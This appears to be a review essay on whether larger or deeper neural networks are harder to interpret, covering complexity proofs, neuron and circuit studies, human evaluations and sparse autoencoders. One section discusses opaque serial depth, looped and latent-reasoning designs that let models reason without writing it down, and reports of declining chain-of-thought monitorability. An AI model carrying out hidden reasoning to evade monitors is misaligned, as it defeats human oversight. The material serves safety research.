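In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) asks whether a scientist who correctly predicts a thunderstorm with a neural network understands why it happened. He assumes the scientist knows how to train the network and read its output, but not how it works inside. One of his examples is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather nearly as well as a leading conventional model, although their developers used almost no knowledge of meteorology.

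He writes out the network's prediction as an argument:

1. The atmosphere was in a certain state at the start.
2. Its later state depends on its earlier state in the way that the network calculates.
3. Therefore, it will be in a certain state later.

This is an explanation only if the second step contains something like a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism. In a conventional simulation, that step contains the known equations of fluid flow, but in a neural network it might contain a law or merely a useful correlation. Beisbart argues that scientists usually don't know whether a weather network contains an explanation, so they can't accept the explanation or reason with it.

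This is also his main disagreement with Sullivan. Scientists could have excellent evidence that a network tracks real patterns in the atmosphere and still not know whether it contains an explanation of them. Looking inside may help, but Beisbart describes one such case as "explanation in, explanation out", because the network from which researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation had two of Newton's other laws built in.

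Beisbart agrees with Duede that networks are useful for discovery, and he thinks scientists can learn about causes by running a model repeatedly with different inputs. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) did this with a random forest trained on climate data. It reproduced the observed rise in global temperature only when they included the warming effect of human activity, which suggests that human activity caused at least part of the rise. The inference requires that the model is accurate for the changed inputs and that changing one input doesn't also change a cause the model leaves out. Scientists must already know a good deal about the climate to judge whether both requirements are met. Even then, they learn that human activity matters but not how it warms the planet.

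Beisbart sees one way scientists might conclude that a network contains an explanation before they know what the explanation is. If a network successfully predicted an extremely broad range of phenomena, it would be hard to believe that it relied only on correlations. He thinks the networks scientists use today are too specialised for this argument, but leaves open whether it could work for future ones.

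## Whether more layers make a network harder to explain

Critics of scale claim that larger models are harder to understand, and by "larger" they often mean deeper. Kaiser and colleagues assumed this when they scored a network's intelligibility by its number of layers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tried to prove it in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*.

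### The smallest change that flips the answer

They judged a type of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about its decisions. One of these questions, called "minimum change required", applies to a model that answers yes or no and an input made of yes-or-no facts. The question is whether changing at most k of those facts, for a given number k, can flip the model's answer. Someone whose loan application failed might ask this to find out what would have made it succeed.

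If a model just adds up weighted facts, a computer can quickly find the fewest facts that would have to change to reverse a decision. Suppose an applicant is 4 points below the pass mark, and changing three facts would add 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. Taking the largest gains first shows that passing takes two changes. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of changing one fact can depend on the others, so this method can fail. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five facts out of 1,000.

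Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether a neural network's output can be changed by altering at most a given number of input features is NP-complete. A proposed change can be checked quickly by running the network on the altered input, but no method can always find such a change quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Quick methods do exist for linear models and decision trees. The result doesn't show that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones, because the proof already works for networks with only a few layers. With more layers, the problem stays in NP because checking an answer still takes only one run of the network.

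To find a difference, the team used parameterized complexity, which studies how a problem's difficulty depends on a chosen number, here k, as well as on the size of the input. Two puzzles about dots joined by lines show why this helps. Vertex Cover asks for k dots that together touch every line. An algorithm can find them in roughly 2^k steps multiplied by the size of the drawing, so a huge drawing is manageable when k is 10. Clique asks for k dots that are all joined to one another. Every known method takes a number of steps that depends on the size of the drawing raised to a power that grows with k, so large drawings become unmanageable even for fairly small k. Both puzzles are NP-complete, but Clique is much harder for small k.

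Researchers sort problems with Clique's kind of difficulty into levels. Barceló and colleagues used a version called the W(Maj) hierarchy, which is based on circuits of majority gates. These gates output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Higher levels correspond to deeper circuits, and a network with more layers can imitate a deeper circuit, so the number of layers now matters. Barceló and colleagues proved that for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the question is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7.

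Networks with 6 layers (t = 1) are no harder than level 10 of the hierarchy, and networks with 36 layers (t = 11) are at least as hard as level 11. If the hierarchy is strict, meaning each level is harder than the one below, then 36-layer networks are harder to explain than 6-layer ones. Under the same assumption, networks with 9t + 27 layers are harder to explain than networks with 3t + 3 layers for every t.

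The theorem can't rank networks that are closer in depth, because their possible levels overlap. Networks with 12 layers fall somewhere between levels 3 and 16, and networks with 6 layers fall between levels 1 and 10. Even the 6-layer networks aren't easy to explain, because level 1 is already as hard as Clique.

The theorem is also about the hardest networks to explain at each depth, and a network trained on real data may be much easier. It covers a single question, and the ranking of models can change with the question. A linear model is easier to explain than a decision tree if the question is which smallest set of facts guarantees the answer, but harder if the question is how many inputs with certain facts get a yes. Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability. Their restriction on the weights, that the number of digits in each can grow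 only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, is less of a problem. For a million neurons it allows on the order of 20 binary digits, and developers commonly store weights in 16 bits.

The ranking of shallow and deep networks also depends on the W(Maj) hierarchy being strict, while the comparison with linear models depends only on P ≠ NP. Neither assumption has been proved.

### Counting concepts in image classifiers

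*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how many units in trained networks respond to something that people have a word for. The result seems to favour deeper networks.

They collected images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. They ran each image through a network and, for each unit, highlighted the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent. Then they compared the highlighted area with the area marked for each concept:

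overlap score = area in both / area in either

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept was above 0.04. A unit that passed for several concepts counted only for the best match. A layer's score was its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts its units detected.

In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the largest number of unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues concluded that deeper architectures appear to allow greater interpretability.

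| Network | Layers | Units in the last convolutional layer | Rank by unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 2,048 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 512 | 2 |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 1,024 | 3 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 256 | 4 |

The ranking doesn't quite follow depth, because VGG-16 ranks above GoogLeNet (which Olah calls InceptionV1) despite having fewer layers. VGG-16 also has half as many units in its last layer as GoogLeNet, so the number of units can't explain the whole ranking. But ResNet-152 has eight times as many units as AlexNet, which gives it many more chances to match a concept.

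Suppose 30 percent of the units in both AlexNet and ResNet-152 detect a concept, and each detector is equally likely to match any of 1,200 concepts. AlexNet would then have about 77 detectors covering 75 different concepts, while ResNet-152 would have about 614 detectors covering 480. ResNet-152 would score more than six times as high, even though a person would be no more likely to understand a unit picked at random from it.

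Bau and colleagues confirmed experimentally that width affects the number of unique detectors. They replaced AlexNet's final layers with a simpler output stage and widened its last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, and the number of unique detectors rose substantially with no added depth. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units brought no significant further increase. A fair test of depth would therefore have to compare networks with equally wide final layers.

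The threshold for counting a unit as a detector is also low. If the highlighted area and the marked area are the same size, a unit can pass when 8 percent of each overlaps the other. The team reports that other thresholds gave the same ranking. For the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by people.

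The count also depends on how a network distributes its concepts among units. The researchers took the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated them, making each new number a random mixture of the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80 percent. The rotated layer still contains the same information, and a network that undoes the rotation in its next step would give the same answers. A low count can therefore mean that a network has the concepts but spreads each one over many units, as in superposition.

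Despite these problems, the study is evidence against a simple trade-off in which each extra layer makes units less meaningful. Networks with more object detectors also tended to do better when the team used their features for a new task, recognising what people in photographs were doing. But finding a unit that detects lamps doesn't explain how the earlier layers detect them. A later study that tested people on nine vision models also found that newer and larger models were no easier to interpret.

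### Whether language models use their layers for new steps

In a transformer, each layer reads a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it, so later layers can build on the results of earlier ones. If language models used all their layers this way, a deeper model would reason in longer chains, and someone explaining it would have more steps to follow.

Experiments that remove layers suggest that many of them are dispensable. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a model's layers without much effect on a broad exam-style benchmark. Other teams found that skipping a middle layer or swapping two neighbouring layers mostly did little harm. Mathematics was the exception in all these studies, which makes sense because solving a problem often requires using one result to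 get the next. Csordás and colleagues therefore concentrated on mathematics.

They gave Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, ten school-level word problems. For each layer, they ran the model with and without it and measured how much the contributions of the later layers changed. They recorded the largest change across all positions and problems so they wouldn't miss a layer the model used only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, and almost none on the computation at later positions in the text, apart from a few layers near the top.

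The second half of the network still affected the next-token prediction. When the team converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the network. The later layers seem mainly to adjust the probabilities of possible next tokens, largely independently of one another.

The team also tested whether harder problems use deeper layers. They gave each layer a number e_l for its effect on later computation and calculated an average position:

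depth score = Σ (l × e_l) / Σ e_l

Here l is the layer's position in the network, so the score rises if later layers contribute more. It didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

Csordás and colleagues also compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, which have 28 and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear formula to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle layers of both models. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the smaller model should have had no good match for them. They conclude that the larger model mostly spreads similar computation over more, smaller steps.

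*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same underuse of depth in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The underuse persisted in models trained to follow instructions and in models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning. The study notes that researchers still need better-validated measures of how much depth a model uses.

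These findings don't show a fixed limit of transformers, because small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics alone did use deeper layers for later steps. The extra layers also have some use, since deeper models tend to score higher on benchmarks even after accounting for other aspects of scale.

Judging by these results, a 48-layer model may not contain many ideas that a 28-layer model lacks, but it may spread each idea over more layers. Csordás and colleagues didn't test whether this spreading makes circuits harder to find.

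### Why layers allow unwritten reasoning

Today's language models often write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down working for a hard mathematics problem. People can read these steps to check what a model is doing, which is much easier than interpreting its activations. They can't read any steps the model takes in its layers between one written token and the next.

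Suppose a task requires 1,000 table lookups, each depending on the result of the last, and a model with 80 layers does one lookup per layer. In an ordinary transformer, information moves only up through the layers and forward to later positions, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again. The model can therefore do at most 80 lookups before it has to write down an intermediate result, unless it finds a shortcut, such as doing several lookups in parallel.

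In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read. The Google DeepMind team counts simple operations on at most two numbers, so the result doesn't depend on how one defines a layer. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

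A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a ReLU. The second takes four, because it also has to add four numbers, which takes two steps. The output takes three, since it multiplies and adds but has no ReLU. The depth could be lower than 9 if there is a shorter way to compute the same function.

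By this method, the opaque serial depth is at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and at most 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. A model with more parameters can even have less depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a mixture-of-experts model, which splits many of its parameters into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. It had 91 billion parameters in 28 layers, and their automatic calculator gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

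Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. Doubling the width adds only four steps per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Kaplan and colleagues compared two transformers that are about equally large and accurate. With a text of 1,024 tokens, the model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 has a depth of about 474, and the model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has a depth of about 3,408. The deeper model therefore has room for about seven times as many unwritten steps.

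Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that opaque serial depth has grown slowly in models with published weights. None that writes out its reasoning exceeds 17,000. Other designs could raise the figure much faster than stacking more layers:

- A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before writing a token. Running them all four times makes it four times as deep without adding any parameters.
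- A latent-reasoning model feeds its internal activations back into its first layer instead of writing a token. After 1,000 such steps, its opaque serial depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass.

A model's opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, improves a block of text over several rounds and passes some internal numbers from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the model's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret those numbers, but only 1.1 times if they can. The higher figure assumes 48 rounds, but the model normally uses 12 to 16.

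Sheffield and colleagues treat tokens as readable if the model first learned to use them by imitating material people can understand, and if later changes haven't turned them into a code for something else. This lets developers calculate a model's depth before training it. The drawback is that a chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary training gradually makes it unintelligible.

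Opaque serial depth is also only an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Llama 3.1 70B seems to use the second half of its layers mostly to adjust its prediction of the next word, so it probably chains together far fewer steps than the limit allows.

### What unwritten reasoning tracks

In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a looped transformer and that this could hide some of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computations in the company's frontier models, including Astra, were less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models',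 but Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear.

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) doubts that looping is responsible for hidden reasoning. According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of the article with a summary, Raschka thinks a stronger model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and has less need to backtrack. That could explain why Astra's reasoning is shorter, but it explains less convincingly why the reasoning is harder to monitor, since a short account can still include the steps that matter.

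OpenAI researchers then studied the causes more broadly in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). Their two indirect measures were how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what appears in its written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase this control. Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes in architecture and as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, measures how badly the model predicts text. A base model has finished its main training on text but hasn't yet had further training as an assistant.

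Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. draganover also argues that architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect.

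If this is right, counting layers will miss much of the problem. Developers can lower perplexity by adding parameters or data without adding layers. A model could therefore get better at reasoning that it doesn't write out, perhaps by making better use of layers that contributed little in earlier models. The number of layers would still limit how many steps it could take in sequence.

The evidence for this is mostly correlational, and models with lower perplexity often also differ in depth, data and training methods. A cleaner experiment would train models with very different numbers of layers to the same perplexity, then compare how well they solve problems without writing out intermediate steps. Kaplan and colleagues came close to doing the training part.

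## Whether more parameters make a network harder to read

Widening a network's layers gives it more neurons to represent its features, which should reduce the overlap between features that makes neurons hard to read. But a larger network also tends to learn more features and has more parts to examine. Which effect matters more depends on whether researchers are studying single neurons, whole circuits or features that another program has extracted.

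### More room for overlapping features

Elhage and colleagues' toy network represented five features in two dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used much larger versions of it, with up to 10,240 features, to study why bigger language models predict better. As in real text, some features were far more common than others. The team controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls weights towards zero.

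With little superposition, the network stored about as many features as it had dimensions and did not represent the rest. Its loss came from the missing features, so the benefit of extra width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network stored all the features, and its loss came mainly from overlaps between them. This loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

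Geometry explains this result. If each feature is an arrow of length one, the overlap between two features is 0 when their arrows are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. However someone arranges ν arrows in m dimensions, the largest overlap (ignoring its sign) is at least

√((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)))

For 50,000 features and a width of 1,000, the overlap is √(49,000/(1,000 × 49,999)), or about 0.031. For a width of 4,000, it is about 0.015. The loss depends on the square of the overlap, and that square falls to about a quarter of its value when the width quadruples.

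The formula gives a minimum, so overlaps in a real network could be much larger. In the toy networks, the most common features came close to the minimum and rare ones overlapped more. Liu and colleagues also examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured overlaps in the table that turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91. They didn't measure overlaps between more abstract features, such as "this text is sarcastic", so the evidence about those is indirect.

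This gives critics of scale some support, because superposition makes networks hard to read and also seems to help them predict. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. But a wider model should be easier to read for anyone who knows which direction represents a feature. Suppose 100 other features are active at strength 1, and each randomly adds or subtracts the minimum overlap. Their combined interference would typically be about 0.31 at a width of 1,000 and 0.15 at 4,000.

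Someone looking at a single neuron benefits much less. Even at a width of 4,000, there are 12.5 features for every neuron, so most features can't have their own neuron. The arrows also don't have to line up with the neurons, because rotating all the arrows together changes what each neuron responds to but leaves every overlap unchanged. An arrow in a random direction in 4,000 dimensions has a typical strength of only 0.016 along any one neuron, so each neuron would respond slightly to thousands of features.

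If the wider model also had four times as many features, the minimum overlap would barely change, rising from 0.0152 to 0.0157. But each neuron would have to help represent as many features as a neuron in the narrower model does.

### More readable neurons, but a smaller share

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied how neurons change with size in language models of up to 30 billion parameters. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in separately trained models. They ran pairs of models on the same roughly 10 million tokens and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart.

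The number of matching neurons, called Rosetta neurons, grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models had from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold range. With a power of 0.6, the largest model would have about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons as the smallest, but their share of all neurons would be almost 80% lower. Untrained networks had very few matches at any size, so having more neurons to compare can't explain the growth.

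Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others remained unselective. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B responded so specifically to JavaScript that the team could use it to pick JavaScript out of code in several languages. It scored 0.98 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09.

Dravid and colleagues explain this pattern as competition for a limited number of neurons. A network reduces its loss most by giving the most important features neurons of their own. When it grows, it uses some of the extra capacity to separate new features and some to make the already separated ones cleaner. The number of cleanly separated features therefore grows more slowly than the network.

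If this is right, a larger model has more neurons that a person could understand, but they make up a smaller share of the total. The evidence for the language models is indirect, because the team measured selectivity by whether a neuron favoured a small set of output tokens and didn't test whether people understood the neuron.

### Testing people on vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could interpret units in nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. A participant who had worked out what the unit detects should choose correctly, and guessing would give the right answer half the time.

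The team tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. One version of the task used photographs as the example images, and another used synthetic images that a program had adjusted until they activated the unit strongly or weakly.

With photographs, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but the more accurate models didn't score higher on interpretability. With synthetic images, people did worse on every model, and people's scores tended to fall as the models' accuracy rose.

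More training data didn't help overall either. The team compared a ResNet and a vision transformer trained on about 1 million images with versions trained on 400 million. Overall scores were about the same, but in the versions trained on more images, later layers were easier to interpret than early ones. This pattern was much weaker in the versions trained on 1 million. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. But the models with more data also had a different training task, matching images with captions instead of assigning labels.

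A score of 80 percent also overstates how well people understood the units. The two new images were normally the ones that activated a unit most and least in the whole collection. Scores for two of the models dropped sharply when the images were slightly less extreme, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. People could often recognise what activated a unit most strongly without understanding its ordinary behaviour.

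In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in the task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which removed most of the useful information. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for a ResNet and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. In the original study, the ResNet had scored 83 percent and the transformer 80, but the transformer was 27 points above its new baseline and the ResNet only 23. Small differences in the original ranking therefore mean little, although the corrected scores don't show a large benefit from scale.

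Colin and colleagues designed a different test and applied it to six vision transformers. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, with only a few active at once. Participants saw examples of a feature, then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to appear. A score of 50 is no better than chance.

| Model | Training | Score for locating features |
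|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 |

ViT-S is smaller than ViT-B, and the other four are about the same size as ViT-B. The larger of the two models trained on labels did better, but the models of similar size differed by up to 15 points. Training therefore seems to have mattered more than parameter count. People did best when a feature appeared in a small, well-defined part of an image, which DINOv3's training specifically encourages.

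Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but they tested too few models (six) to establish that. The correlations for classification and segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but such a small study could easily miss a real trade-off.

Results from other comparisons of vision models are mixed. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable, which suggests that scale helps, but vision transformers were also usually less interpretable. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared saliency maps and similar explanations for eleven models and found no consistent benefit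 from size.

These experiments give little evidence that adding parameters makes units either harder or easier to understand. Developers may need to train for interpretability directly. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, and its built-in measures of interpretability improved with compute. Weight-sparse models also became easier to interpret when OpenAI's researchers widened them. The human studies covered only fairly small networks. By 2023, Google had built a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as the largest model that Zimmermann and colleagues tested.

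### How circuits change with size

Researchers can understand some of what a network does without reading every neuron, by finding the circuit for one task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same circuits in language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same data.

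One task was to finish a sentence in which John and Mary visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink. The next word should be "Mary". The models with at least 160 million parameters used broadly the same method. Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to suppress "John", and a last group copies "Mary" to the end. The smallest model did not learn the task.

The circuits did get bigger in larger models. For each task, Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. Across four tasks, the number of components in the circuit correlated with model size at between 0.6 and 0.9. Someone who understood the method in a small model would have a good idea of what to look for in a larger one, but would have more components to check. They warn that this may not hold for harder tasks, which allow a greater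 variety of methods.

A larger model's circuits can have more connections but make up a smaller share of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits contained 29 to 32 percent of the connections in Pythia-70m but only 2.5 to 3.2 percent in Pythia-1.4b. Pythia-1.4b has roughly 60 times as many possible connections, so its circuits would still have several times as many connections as those in Pythia-70m. The larger model's circuits also reproduced the full model's output less exactly, with the KL divergence (zero if two sets of probabilities are identical) rising from about 0.25 to between 0.51 and 0.65.

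Induction circuits may be an exception. These let a model continue a repeated sequence, so if "A B" appeared earlier in a text, the model predicts "B" when "A" appears again. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found between 3 and 11 attention heads in these circuits for models from 124 million to about 1 billion parameters, and the number did not rise steadily with model size. Pythia 410M had 11 and Pythia 1B had 3.

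### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Small models can't perform many of the tasks that make large ones interesting. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, therefore examined how Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla gave the correct letter 68 percent of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

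The Google DeepMind team measured how much each attention head and each multilayer perceptron (the other main component of a transformer layer) directly raised the score of the correct letter. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 perceptrons, 32 heads and 13 perceptrons accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect.

To check this, the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of those 45 components with their outputs from another question. The model then mostly gave the answer to the other question, which confirmed that the 45 components carry the answer in the final stage. The test couldn't show how the model had worked out which answer was true, a problem the team deliberately left aside.

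They then studied the most important heads, which attend to the letters A, B, C and D and copy the correct one to the output. They found that three dimensions were enough to describe how a head selects a letter. At first these dimensions seemed to represent position in a list, such as "second item".

If that explanation is right, the heads should work equally well with other labels. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads seem to use both a general representation of list position and something specific to the usual letters. Lieberum and colleagues could write a short program that approximately described the heads, but it wouldn't reliably predict what the heads do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

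Their methods for locating important components therefore worked in a model hundreds of times larger than those in most earlier circuit studies. The attempt to find out what the components represent only partly succeeded, and the study can't show whether the model's size was the reason, because the smaller Chinchilla models had no working circuit to compare it with.

### Whether architecture matters more than size

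Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the type of attention a model uses affects its circuits more than its size does. The study compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. It switched off attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance on a task fell by 80 percent. The tasks were identifying a name (as in the John and Mary example), continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

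| Model | Heads to switch off: names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than any effect of size. Pythia-160M couldn't continue repeated sequences in the first place, so its figure for that task means little. The result for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives eight ablations but its table gives one.

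Size has no consistent effect within the Pythia family. The number of heads in the circuit rose on all three tasks from 1.4 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. But when Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it knew, instead of only the facts all three models knew, the number of heads fell with size, from 135 to 36 to 4. The same model can seem to have a compact or a widely scattered circuit depending on the questions.

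The comparison between families also mixes the effect of attention with other differences. Pythia and Qwen2.5 trained on different data with different methods and divide text into tokens differently. For the factual task, the Pythia models completed sentences, while the Qwen2.5 models answered questions. Venkatesh acknowledges that only a comparison of models identical except for their attention could isolate its effect.

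The number of ablations also isn't directly comparable between the two families. An attention head uses a query to determine what to look for, keys to find it and values to determine what to copy. Each head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while in Qwen2.5 several heads share them. A layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads but only four sets of keys and values, so removing one set disables seven heads, a quarter of the layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it disables half the layer. Removing one head from Pythia-6.9B disables only one of the 32 in its layer. Some of the apparent concentration in Qwen2.5 may therefore arise because each ablation disables a larger share of a layer.

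Finding a bottleneck in a network doesn't explain how the network performs a task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Switching off that layer's attention reduced factual accuracy by 97.2 percent in the 1.5B model and 92.8 percent in the 7B model. But every later layer relies on the first layer's output, so the damage might come from giving those layers corrupted input, even if the first layer doesn't store the facts. Earlier research on other models found that facts were mostly stored in the perceptrons of middle and later layers.

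Venkatesh also switched off random heads in the middle layers and found no such damage. This shows that the first layer is unusually important, but not that it does anything specific to names or facts. It would be useful to test whether the first-layer ablation also ruins the model's predictions on unrelated text.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. By that standard, Tigges and colleagues' account of John and Mary is an explanation, since it describes what each group of heads contributes. The Qwen2.5 bottleneck only shows researchers where to look. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a related problem in models of up to 4 billion parameters, a trade-off between how consistent circuits are across examples of a task and how much they differ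 from circuits for other tasks. It leaves open whether the trade-off would disappear in larger models.

### What sparse autoencoders recover

If features don't line up with neurons or heads, researchers need another way to find them. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a list of activations, h, from a large dictionary of directions:

ĥ = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Here ĥ is the rebuilt version of h, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, aᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant list. A common training method minimises

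‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

This penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features, with λ setting the balance. Other versions fix the number of active features. Those that Colin and colleagues trained for ViT-B split 768 activations into 7,680 features and allowed 38 to be active for each small image patch.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to the company's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers made this feature extremely active, the model began claiming to be the bridge, which was good evidence that the feature affected the model's behaviour.

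But the dictionaries were incomplete. They accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations of one middle layer, typically with fewer than 300 features active at a time. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active. Claude could name all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. Rarer concepts in text required larger dictionaries, so a model that can state more obscure facts probably needs a larger dictionary.

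A dictionary that accounts for 65 percent of the activations may not explain 65 percent of the behaviour, because a small part of the activations may be crucial to an answer. OpenAI tested behaviour more directly the same year, using a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When its researchers replaced the model's activations with ones rebuilt from the dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

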